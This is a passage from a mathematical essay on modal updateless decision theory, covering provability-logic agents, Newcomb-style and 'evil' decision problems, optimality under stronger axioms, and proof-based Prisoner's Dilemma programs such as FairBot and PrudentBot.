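A *modal decision theory* is a list of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ in the outcome letters, where Tᵢ states the condition for taking action i. Here every letter must be inside a box, because the agent has to rely on what it can prove about the world. The world can run the agent and use the result, but an agent that ran the world would start an endless regress. Fallenstein suggested this pair of definitions in the same discussion.

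Without the restriction, some pairings of agent and world would have no solution. For example, an agent with the rule a ↔ u in a world with the rule u ↔ ¬a would have to satisfy a ↔ ¬a, which is impossible. One box anywhere on the loop from action to outcome and back would prevent this, so an agent could also run the world if the world only proved things about the agent. Requiring the box on the agent's side lets us combine every decision theory with every decision problem.

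To combine them, we replace each uⱼ in the decision theory with Pⱼ. Every action letter is then inside a box, so the fixed point theorem gives a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ without letters that solves the equations. Putting these into the decision problem gives the outcomes U₁, …, Uₙ. Writing A for the first list and U for the second, we have

A ↔ T(U) and U ↔ P(A).

Fallenstein's *On notation for modal UDT* concedes that naming A and U separately each time is annoying. But T and P have free propositional variables, while A and U have definite truth values. Because the solution is unique, each decision theory takes one definite action and gets one definite outcome in each decision problem, so we can compare how well different theories do.

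### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the decision theory that carries out the following search:

```
Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
    For each outcome j, go through the actions in order.
        If PA proves aᵢ → uⱼ, take action i and stop.
If every search fails, take action 1.
```

To write this as a formula, note that the agent takes action i because of outcome j exactly if □(aᵢ → uⱼ) is true and all earlier searches fail. So aᵢ is equivalent to a disjunction with one part for each outcome:

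aᵢ ↔ "for some j, □(aᵢ → uⱼ), and ¬□(aₖ → uₗ) for every earlier pair".

Action 1 also has a part for the case in which every search fails. For two actions and two outcomes, this comes to

a₂ ↔ ¬□(a₁ → u₁) ∧ [□(a₂ → u₁) ∨ (¬□(a₁ → u₂) ∧ □(a₂ → u₂))],

and the formula for a₁ is the negation of the right side.

The right sides still contain action letters, but a decision theory should contain only outcome letters. Since the action letters are all inside boxes, we can solve for them first, treating the outcome letters as ordinary variables. *A primer on provability logic* notes that letters inside boxes before this step stay inside boxes afterward, so the result is a modal decision theory.

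Slepnev's original version first collects all provable implications from actions to outcomes, then takes the action whose outcome ranks highest. It chooses the same action as the best-first search, apart from differences in tie-breaking and the default action, because the first implication that search finds is also the best one in the collection. The best-first form is much easier to write down. Fallenstein's tutorial translates Slepnev's version by working out what the program would do for every possible set of provable implications. With two actions and four outcomes, there are eight implications, so there are 256 sets.

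### Working out the choice

Suppose that action 2 brings the better of two outcomes, so that u₁ ↔ a₂ and u₂ ↔ a₁. The method of heights gives this table:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(a₁ → u₁) | true | false | false |
| □(a₂ → u₁) | true | true | true |
| Action taken | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome | u₂ | u₁ | u₁ |

At height 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes the first action on its list and gets the worse outcome. This makes a₁ → u₁ false at height 0, so the first search fails at all later heights. At those heights the second search succeeds and the agent takes action 2. Since this holds at every height above 0, the agent really does take action 2. The sentence a₂ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so PA+1 proves that the agent takes action 2, but PA does not.

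Newcomb's problem takes one more step, because the agent starts by looking for a way to get $1,001,000 and there is none.

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(a₁ → u₁): one-boxing pays $1,001,000 | true | false | false |
| □(a₂ → u₁): two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | true | true | false |
| □(a₁ → u₂): one-boxing pays $1,000,000 | true | true | true |
| Action taken | one-boxing | two-boxing | one-boxing |
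| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

At height 1, the agent two-boxes for a spurious reason. The only lower height is 0, where "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000" is true only because the agent one-boxes. When the agent two-boxes at height 1, it gets $1,000, which is a counterexample to that statement. From height 2 upward, the counterexample rules out $1,001,000, so the agent one-boxes for $1,000,000. PA+2 can prove that the agent one-boxes, but PA and PA+1 cannot.

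### Why the agent needs no separate chicken rule

Modal UDT has no rule that makes the agent take an action that it provably does not take. But the agent still chooses correctly whenever the formulas of the decision problem contain no boxes, because PA can then prove what each action leads to. Let v be the best outcome that any action brings. PA proves that some action leads to v, so the agent's search stops at v or earlier. Suppose it stops at the implication "if I take action i, outcome w follows". The agent then takes action i, and because PA is sound, w really follows. Since w is at least as good as v, and no action brings anything better than v, the agent gets the best outcome available. This argument holds even if the implication is spurious.

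Slepnev calls a problem fair if every choice logically implies an outcome and the agent can prove the implication. The argument covers all such problems, as long as the outcome of an action does not depend on how the agent chose it.

Searching from the best outcome down protects the agent, just as starting every search at the highest payoff protects Benson-Tilsen's agents. A proof that the agent does not take action i would make the search stop at u₁, and by soundness the agent would get u₁. So if no action can bring u₁, PA cannot rule out any action, which is what the chicken rule would ensure. Demski therefore describes the search as containing an implicit chicken rule.

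One can see the implicit rule at work in the tables. As long as no action has brought u₁, the agent takes action 1 at height 0, action 2 at height 1, action 3 at height 2, and so on. At each height, the next action on the list has not yet occurred, so it counts as provably leading to u₁. There are two ways this can end:

- If no action brings u₁, the agent goes through its whole list. Every action then occurs at some height together with its actual outcome, so PA proves no other outcome for it. From then on, the agent takes the action with the best actual outcome.
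- If action b is the first on the list that brings u₁, the agent takes it at height b − 1 and at every later height. It never gets to the actions after b, so PA proves that it does not take them, and proves every outcome for each of them.

Some spurious implications are therefore still provable. Slepnev's article originally stated that none were, and Fallenstein corrected this with a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent considers the $10 bill first and 10 is the highest payoff on its list. PA then proves that the agent takes the $10, so it also proves "if I take the $5, I get 10". This does no harm because the agent already gets the highest payoff. The corrected claim is that the agent either gets the highest outcome on its list or finds no spurious implications.

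In this example, the agent also has more self-knowledge under the implicit rule, because PA can prove that it takes the $10, which PA could not do under the explicit rule. If the $5 bill came first on the list, however, the agent would take the $5 at height 0, and PA could not prove which bill it takes under the implicit rule either.

After seeing the modal version, Slepnev could not remember why the earlier agents had needed an explicit rule. Fallenstein answered that those agents recorded only one payoff for each action, which could be a spurious, low one. Demski added that the explicit rule is still useful for agents that compare conditional probabilities, because it keeps every action possible and the probabilities therefore defined.

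### Policies and coin flips

An action can also consist of several answers. Slepnev's slides apply the method to the absent-minded driver, a problem adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). To get home, a driver has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second, but cannot remember which one they are at. At each intersection, the driver sees the result of a new coin flip.

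Let h mean that the driver continues on heads, and t that the driver continues on tails. The four sequences of flips are equally likely:

| First flip | Second flip | The driver gets home if |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | never |
| heads | tails | h ∧ ¬t |
| tails | heads | t ∧ ¬h |
| tails | tails | never |

The agent ranks outcomes by how many of the four sequences get the driver home. It first looks for a combination of answers that provably succeeds in all four, then for one that succeeds in three, and so on. PA proves that continuing on heads and exiting on tails succeeds in exactly one, and no combination does better. By the soundness argument, the agent chooses a policy that succeeds with probability 1/4. No coin could do better, since a driver who continues with probability p gets home with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

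This calculation uses probability only to rank outcomes. Demski points out that the letters could stand for expected payoffs in general, if the agent knows the exact probabilities. In complicated situations the agent could seldom calculate these payoffs exactly, so Demski suggests looking for provable lower bounds instead. That would let the approach apply more widely, though it would still not use any theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

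### Logical causality

Slepnev presents modal UDT as a way to make sense of influence where ordinary causation is absent. The sentence 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4. Still, an agent that is itself a sentence of arithmetic can choose its truth value according to what that truth value provably implies. Slepnev calls the resulting connection between action and outcome "logical causality" and introduces it with the simplest possible agent, a ↔ □(a → o), where o is the outcome the agent wants:

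| The world | Solution for a | Is a true? | Is o true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o ↔ ⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| o ↔ ⊥ | □⊥ | no | no |
| o ↔ a | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| o ↔ ¬a | □⊥ | no | yes |

The last two rows are the two chocolate offers. The agent gets what it wants in every world except the one where o is false whatever the agent does. Both a and o are fixed sentences, and neither has an open place where the other could be substituted. They are connected because a contains the code number of o.

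Provable implication is weaker than causation. In the first row, for example, PA proves a → o only because o is true in any case, so the agent's answer makes no difference. But to choose the best action, the agent only needs to know that an outcome accompanies an action, not that the action causes it.

Demski objects that the name "logical causality" suggests an account of arbitrary mathematical suppositions, such as "What if π = 3?", while Slepnev's method handles only suppositions about the agent's own actions. The method cannot handle π = 3 because PA refutes it and therefore proves that anything would follow from it. The agent's actions are different because, unlike the value of π, they depend on what is proved about them. If there is a proof that the agent does not take some action, the agent either takes that action or gets the best outcome on its list anyway.

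The method does not even answer every question about the agent's own actions. In Fallenstein's example with the $10 bill first, PA proves both "if I take the $5, I get 5" and "if I take the $5, I get 10". The agent chooses correctly, but these proofs give incompatible answers about what it would have got by taking the $5 bill.

### Calculating the choice by computer

When Slepnev's article appeared, Fallenstein hoped for an "interpreter" that would take modal UDT written as a program with an oracle and use modal logic to find out what it does. In 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote one in Haskell, building on the program that had checked the examples of Barasz and colleagues. The user supplies the decision problem, a default action and a number n, and the program works out what modal UDT does when it searches for proofs in PA+n. The definition of modal UDT takes only a few lines of code,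 so variations are easy to try. The calculation is also fast. If the decision problem has m actions, k outcomes and no boxes, the agent's formulas contain at most mk different boxed implications, so the values settle by height mk.

Fallenstein and Soares tried the program on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts the million in the box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. The program calculated that modal UDT, searching in PA, takes its default action, whichever that is. They had earlier reached a different answer at a whiteboard, and they found a mistake when they rechecked that proof. A table of heights confirms the program's answer for an agent that considers one-boxing first. The agent one-boxes at height 0, two-boxes at heights 1 and 2, and one-boxes at height 3. By then each action has occurred with two different payoffs, so from height 4 upward every search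 fails and the agent takes its default action. It does not get the million, even if its default is to one-box, because PA does not prove that it one-boxes.

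## Which decision problems the modal agent solves

Modal UDT gets the best available outcome whenever the formulas of the decision problem contain no boxes. With boxes, it can fail. For example, it doesn't get the million when the predictor in Newcomb's problem searches for a proof of one-boxing. A stronger consistency axiom always fixes the failure if the boxes contain no action letters, but there may be no fix if they do.

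### Fair problems

Any decision theory fails on a problem that penalizes agents for using it. The writer drnickbone gives the example of a predictor that fills the second box unless the agent runs timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky proposed. A TDT agent does badly here, but no choice of boxes would have helped, so the result doesn't count against the way TDT chooses. In a fair problem, an agent's payoff depends only on what it does.

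Fallenstein expressed this condition in GL. Let a and b be the action letters of two agents. A decision problem P is *provably extensional* if

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

which means that PA proves that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This may look automatic, since GL allows one formula to replace an equivalent one even inside boxes. But that rule requires a proof that the formulas are equivalent, and here the two agents need only act alike in fact. Suppose a world pays out if □a₁ is true. One agent always takes action 1, so its a₁ is ⊤. Another takes action 1 exactly if PA is consistent, so its a₁ is ¬□⊥. Both take action 1, but only the first gets paid, because PA does not prove its own consistency.

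A problem with all its action letters outside boxes is provably extensional. Conversely, every provably extensional problem is equivalent to one of this kind. Such a problem amounts to a payoff table, with a formula for each statement "action i brings outcome j". These formulas contain no action letters, but they may contain boxes. If they do, the payoff table can change from height to height before it settles, and PA may be unable to prove which outcome an action brings.

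### Evil problems

drnickbone also found problems that satisfy the fairness condition and still defeat a chosen theory. In one, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The first box holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent reasons that its choice matches the simulated one, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the box is full, take both, and leave with $1,001,000. The payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes, since the simulation runs the same way whoever is choosing.

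*Identity and quining in UDT* discusses an "anti-Newcomb problem" with the same payoffs, $1,000,000 for UDT and $1,001,000 for a rival theory. If the problem targets a theory that two-boxes, that theory loses nothing, because the second box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. Fallenstein's version defeats every modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. It gives the best outcome to an agent that acts differently from T, and the second-best outcome to an agent that acts the same.

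To construct it, write a for the actual agent's action and b for T's, and define

```
F₁(a, b)  =  ¬(a ↔ b)      best outcome: the actions differ
F₂(a, b)  =  a ↔ b         second-best outcome: they agree
```

with ⊥ for any further outcomes. The letters in T are all inside boxes, so by the fixed point theorem there is a list of formulas B, without letters, such that

B ↔ T(F(B, B)).

The problem is then P(a) = F(a, B). Since F(B, B) is P(B), the equation for B is the one that defines what T does in P. So T always agrees with B and gets the second-best outcome. None of the letters a is inside a box, so the problem is provably extensional. Whatever action T takes, an agent that always takes some other action gets the best outcome.

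For modal UDT with two actions, the method of heights gives:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT takes | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 |
| Action 1 brings | second best | best | second best |
| Action 2 brings | best | second best | best |

At height 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1. It does not get the best outcome, which makes this a counterexample to "if I take action 1, I get the best outcome". At height 1 the same statement about action 2 has no counterexample yet, so the agent takes action 2. It again misses the best outcome, which gives a counterexample to that statement too. From height 2 upward, the agent instead acts on a proof that action 1 brings the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

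Modal UDT makes no mistake in its reasoning. PA proves that this agent gets the second-best outcome whichever action it takes, because B is the agent's own action. The same kind of link between choice and prediction makes one-boxing right in Newcomb's problem. In that sense the agent has no better action available, and its failure is visible only in comparison with a different agent in the same world.

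Christiano pointed out that an agent can escape such a trap by randomizing, if the world cannot observe the random choice. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone had already covered this case with a ten-box problem. The predictor puts the million in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. An agent that uses the simulated theory has at most a one-in-ten chance of getting the million, which it achieves by choosing uniformly. This creates a tie, so the million is in box 1, and agents that use other theories can work this out and take that box.

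### Optimality with the right axioms

No modal decision theory is best on every fair problem. But Fallenstein proved that for each provably extensional problem there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it searches for proofs in PA+φ.

The simplest choice of φ is the true payoff table. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome that an agent who always takes action i really gets, and let φ state all these facts together. The proof has three steps:

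1. Every agent takes some action i and, by extensionality, gets f(i). So no agent can do better than the best of these outcomes, which we call v. Let k be an action that brings v.
2. PA+φ proves "if I take action k, I get v". By extensionality, an agent that takes action k gets what an agent that always takes it would get, and φ states that this is v.
3. Modal UDT therefore stops at this proof or an earlier one. Since PA is sound and φ is true, PA+φ is sound too, so the soundness argument for problems without boxes applies again and the agent gets an outcome as good as v.

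*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version of the result, which Christiano suggested. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory T if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action T takes and which outcome T gets. Suppose PA+φ proves that T takes action i and gets outcome j. By extensionality, it also proves that modal UDT would get j by taking i. The search therefore stops at that pair or at one at least as good. The agent needs only the relevant facts about one successful rival, not an axiom that lists all the payoffs.

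Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that the axiom need not mention the problem. The payoff table φ is a true formula without letters, so it is true at every height from some n upward, and PA+n proves it. A strong enough consistency axiom can therefore replace φ. The truth value of a formula stops changing by the height equal to its number of boxes, so n can be the number of boxes in φ. According to the essay, Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

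In the evil problem for modal UDT over PA, the payoffs settle at height 2, so the axiom ¬□□⊥ is enough to solve it. With this axiom, a search succeeds at a given height if its conditional holds at all lower heights from 2 upward. At heights 0, 1 and 2 there are no such heights to check, so every search succeeds and the agent takes action 1. At height 2 this brings the second-best outcome. From height 3 upward, the agent finds no proof that action 1 brings the best outcome but finds one for action 2, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

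The weaker axiom ¬□⊥ also works, even though PA+1 cannot prove which action modal UDT over PA takes. So the theorem gives a sufficient axiom, but not the weakest one.

Every agent in the series, including modal UDT over PA+2, has its own evil problem. In its evil problem, the agent that searches in PA+n takes action 1 up to height n, action 2 at height n + 1, and action 1 at all greater heights. Another calculation by heights shows that modal UDT over PA+m gets the best outcome in that problem if m is greater than n and the second best otherwise. So no single n is sufficient for all fair problems, although each problem has a sufficient n.

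A program that could read the problem's formulas would not need to fix n in advance. Because GL is decidable, it could calculate the payoff table and take the best action. Such a program is not a modal decision theory, because its choice depends on more than what is provable about the outcomes. It is also still subject to drnickbone's argument, since a world can run the program on a description of that world and reward the opposite action.

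### Does the winner only think longer?

Christiano objected that evil problems are less damaging than they look. To beat the simulated agent, a rival must work out what that agent does, which takes strictly more thinking than the agent did itself. An agent allowed to think for eleven years can unsurprisingly answer a question that an agent allowed ten years cannot. On this view, the rival has more information but is no wiser, and UDT would do as well if someone told it the rival's decision.

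The objection needs adjusting in the modal setting, because the agent that always takes action 2 does no reasoning. It wins by luck, but anyone who chose it for this problem on its merits would have needed the extra axioms. Christiano's version of the theorem supports the adjusted objection, since on fair problems modal UDT matches any rival whose success it can prove.

Modal UDT can also fail on fair problems that contain no simulation of anyone. Suppose action 1 leads to the best outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 does if it is not. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT over PA takes action 1 at height 0, action 2 at height 1, action 1 at height 2 and action 2 from then on, so it gets the second-best outcome. It fails because it lacks a relevant fact about arithmetic, and over PA+1 it takes action 1 at every height.

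A decision theory can go wrong in its information about what actions bring about or in its use of that information. The theorem shows that, given sufficient information, modal UDT uses it correctly on provably extensional problems. The theorem does not provide a way to recognize which unprovable sentences are true, and an agent that adopted a false axiom would lose the guarantee. It also assumes a halting oracle and a world that responds only to what the agent does.

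### The only optimal procedure in transparent worlds

In the simplest fair problems, PA proves a payoff for each action. Benson-Tilsen calls such worlds *transparent* and shows that an agent that is optimal in all of them has to use the chicken rule. His theorem about search orders covered agents that go through fixed lists of finitely many payoffs, while this result allows infinitely many possible payoffs and almost any procedure. The agent may ask an oracle whether PA proves "if I take action a, I get u", for any a and u, and use the answers in any way, as long as it reaches a decision for every set of answers that might arise.

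In a transparent world, the oracle confirms one payoff for an action, or every payoff if PA rules the action out. To find out what an agent does, we first suppose that the oracle confirms every payoff for every action, and see which action the agent would take. We then suppose that the oracle confirms only the real payoff for that action, and see what the agent would do next. We continue until the agent repeats an action. Benson-Tilsen proves, using Löb's theorem, that the agent really takes the repeated action. The suppositions correspond to heights 0, 1, 2 and so on.

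Now suppose that an agent repeats an action before it has gone through the whole list. Then the real payoff of some action b played no part in the calculation, so we can change the world to give b the highest payoff, and the agent will still not take it. An agent that is optimal in all these worlds must therefore go through every action. As long as PA appears to rule out some actions, the agent must take one of those actions, which is the chicken rule. After that, it must take the action with the highest payoff. It has some freedom in the order in which it goes through the actions, and the order may depend on the payoffs it has already found.

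Best-first search does not avoid this result, because there is no highest payoff to start from when payoffs are unbounded. Starting with the symbol ∞ instead amounts to checking whether PA proves that the agent does not take the action.

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent could be optimal without deciding what to do for every possible set of answers, since some of those sets never occur. The restriction to transparent worlds is more serious. An oracle would confirm everything if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot rule this out. So if the world contains another agent with an oracle, PA may be unable to prove any payoffs.

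### Predictors that search for proofs

In a provably extensional problem the world in effect runs the agent and uses the result. A predictor that instead asks what PA proves about the agent puts the action letter inside a box. The Newcomb predictor that requires a proof of one-boxing is an example. The table shows how modal UDT over PA misses the million if one-boxing is both its first and its default action:

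| Height | Is the second box full? | Proof at which the search stops | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | one-boxing pays $1,001,000 | one-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | yes | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-boxing | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | no | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-boxing | $1,000 |
| 3 | no | one-boxing pays $1,000,000 | one-boxing | $0 |
| 4 and above | no | none | one-boxing (default) | $0 |

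The agent takes only one box, which is empty. With two-boxing as the default, it would get $1,000. A program that simply one-boxes gets $1,000,000, because PA proves that it one-boxes.

Stronger axioms do not help here. If the agent searches in PA+n while the predictor still searches in PA, the agent one-boxes at every height up to n, and the rest of the pattern follows n heights later. In the fair problems, a consistency axiom ruled out the misleading heights. This predictor looks at all heights, so the agent's actions at low heights, where it relies on spurious proofs, still affect its payoff.

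Patrick LaVictoire, who worked out the example with Herreshoff, showed that changing the decision theory cannot solve the general problem. He used two worlds with two actions each. The first pays out only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the second only if PA proves that it takes action 2. An agent that always takes action 1 wins in the first world, and one that always takes action 2 wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both. A modal decision theory consists of boxed sentences joined by ordinary connectives. All boxed sentences are true at height 0, so the agent takes the same action at that height in every world. If that is action 1, there is no world in which PA can prove that the agent takes action 2, and vice versa.

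The method of heights shows that no single agent can win in both worlds if the predictors search in PA+n, for any n. Both predictors' searches succeed at all heights up to n, whatever the agent does. The two worlds therefore look the same to the agent at those heights, so it takes the same action in both at height n, but winning in both would require different actions. This contradicts a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, which suggests that one agent could win in both worlds if the predictors searched in PA+1.

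The essay itself tests a weaker hope that LaVictoire had expressed as a conjecture. It uses *escalating* modal UDT, whose first search is in PA+1, its second in PA+2, and so on, so that later searches can rely on the consistency of the earlier systems. The conjecture was that a predictor with a much stronger system would always predict this agent correctly, and that the agent would then choose the best action given a correct prediction. Two worlds refute the two halves. Both pay 5 for action 2, and what they pay for action 1 depends on whether PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2:

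| | Action 1 pays, if there is a proof | Action 1 pays, if there is none | The agent takes | An agent that always takes action 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 10 | 0 | action 2, for 5 | 0 |
| Second world | 0 | 10 | action 2, for 5 | 10 |

In the first world the predictor fails to find a proof. The agent takes action 1 at every height up to 101, so only PA+102 and stronger systems prove that it takes action 2. In the second world the prediction is correct, but the agent does not get the payoff of 10. To prove that action 1 pays 10, it would have to prove that PA+100 does not prove some sentence, which implies that PA+100 is consistent. Its searches stop long before they reach a system that strong.

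Escalation helps a little against the predictor in Newcomb's problem. A table of heights shows that escalating modal UDT two-boxes from height 7 upward and gets $1,000. Its later searches are strong enough to find that the second box is empty, but by then the box's contents depend on what the agent does at lower heights. LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because an updateless agent should plainly one-box here.

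### Agents that simulate their predictor

Extra reasoning power can do more harm than this. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which it credits to Gary Drescher. The agent can calculate the prediction before choosing, so it treats the contents of the second box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty.

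In the essay's formal model, the predictor searches for proofs up to a certain length in ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice), which proves that PA is sound. The agent searches in PA with no limit on length. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its result by tracing every step. This leaves two cases:

- If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so the agent two-boxes.
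- If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and proves nothing better, so the agent two-boxes.

All this has a short proof in ZFC. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

The result reverses if the two exchange methods, so that the agent carries out the finite search in ZFC and the predictor searches all PA proofs. Since the agent's run is finite, ZFC proves that the predictor will find a correct proof of whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It cannot prove that either action pays $1,001,000, so it one-boxes and gets the million. This is the essay's "agent trusts predictor" case, in which the agent can prove that the prediction is right but cannot calculate it first.

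*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains both results without limits on proof length. It gives one side a halting oracle for ZFC. The other side uses a more powerful oracle and reasons in PA plus every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this check". The failure therefore occurs even when no search is cut off, as long as the agent can settle the prediction as a mathematical fact and the predictor can prove how the agent will react.

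A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* argues that the losing agent's result is worrying, even if the agent has no reason to trust the prediction because its system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The worry is that PA proves that one-boxing pays $0 and does not prove that it pays $1,000,000. Search order can help in the five-and-ten problem, but no search order would help here, because PA proves only the unfavorable payoff.

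The same disadvantage appears when two players bargain. In an example that *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes from Soares and Fallenstein, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to no more than 10, each player receives that many dollars. The human knows only that the agent predicts well, so he writes 9 and expects it to adapt. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1, which is the best reply. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1 because the agent can predict the human in more detail than the human can predict the agent.

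## Agents that prove things about each other

In Newcomb's problem, one program reasons about another that has no stake in the result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code, each is both agent and predictor. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs play only once and need not be copies of each other.

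### Cooperating with copies

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently found a program that uses quining to compare its source code with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A player facing CliqueBot gets 2 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so two copies are a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

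The weakness is that the programs must be identical to cooperate. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. A program could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its author would have to think of them all in advance.

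Running the opponent's code to see what it does is more flexible, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε, and otherwise running its opponent and copying the result. Each simulation then has some chance of ending the chain. Programs that search for proofs avoid the infinite loop without randomness.

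### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues trace the idea to a 2010 post by Slepnev, whose version searched for proofs up to a fixed length. The version here has an oracle and no limit. If X(Y) is the sentence "X cooperates with Y", FairBot's rule for any opponent X is

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

FairBot is unexploitable because PA is sound: if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, it does.

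It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. If the programs are identical, the sentence that they cooperate is Henkin's sentence, which PA proves. But they need not be identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

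```
1.  □B → A                      the first program's rule
2.  □A → B                      the second program's rule
3.  □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B)        a proof of both gives a proof of each
4.  □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)          from 1, 2 and 3
5.  A ∧ B                       Löb's theorem, from 4
```

Barasz and colleagues call this a Löbian circle. Only the first two lines concern the programs, and they say only what each program does if a certain proof exists. The programming languages and the coding of sentences as numbers therefore make no difference. Even the proof systems can differ, as long as each proves everything that PA proves. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 cooperates with one that searches in PA with the false axiom □⊥, although the two systems contradict each other. (The second program is not unexploitable, because it also cooperates with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent.)

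FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, and cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Against CooperateBot it gets 2, when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to counter the view that this is decent rather than wasteful. You have a cold and would rather stay home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in the hospital, which might help it spread, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out. If the virus could predict your behavior and mutate accordingly, you would have a reason to bargain with it.

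### PrudentBot

PrudentBot is meant to defect against CooperateBot without losing FairBot's cooperation. It cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Since "PA+1 proves P" is □(¬□⊥ → P), the rule is

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second stops it from cooperating with CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot. The formula for PrudentBot cooperating with CooperateBot reduces to □□⊥, which is true at heights 0 and 1 and false at all greater heights, so PrudentBot defects.

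FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition. Its move against DefectBot is □⊥, meaning that it cooperates exactly if PA is inconsistent, because only an inconsistent PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves this. Only the first condition remains, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot's rule is the same with the names exchanged, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot's move against DefectBot is also □⊥, so it meets its own second condition and cooperates with itself by the same argument.

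If PrudentBot ran the second test in PA instead, FairBot would pass only if PA proved its own consistency (□¬□⊥). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this is equivalent to □⊥, so FairBot would fail. The altered PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against itself. Both programs defect against DefectBot because they fail to find a proof, and PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in PA. The second test could also use a system stronger than PA+1. PrudentBot would then cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable, since the first condition would not change.

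Each entry in the table below gives the row program's move, the column program's move, and the row program's payoff.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 |
| DefectBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 |
| FairBot | C, C: 2 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
| PrudentBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

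PrudentBot does as well against each of these four opponents as any program in the table. Any pairing of FairBots and PrudentBots is also a program equilibrium, since no program can score more than 2 against an unexploitable opponent.

Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that intelligent agents would cooperate in a real one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their setting assumes that agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the versions that limit the proof search might take impractically long to run. The agents must also be able to prove theorems about each other's code, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes is difficult when the opponent is a large neural network.

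### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class of players whose matches the method of heights can settle. A *modal agent* is a player X whose move against any opponent Z satisfies

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

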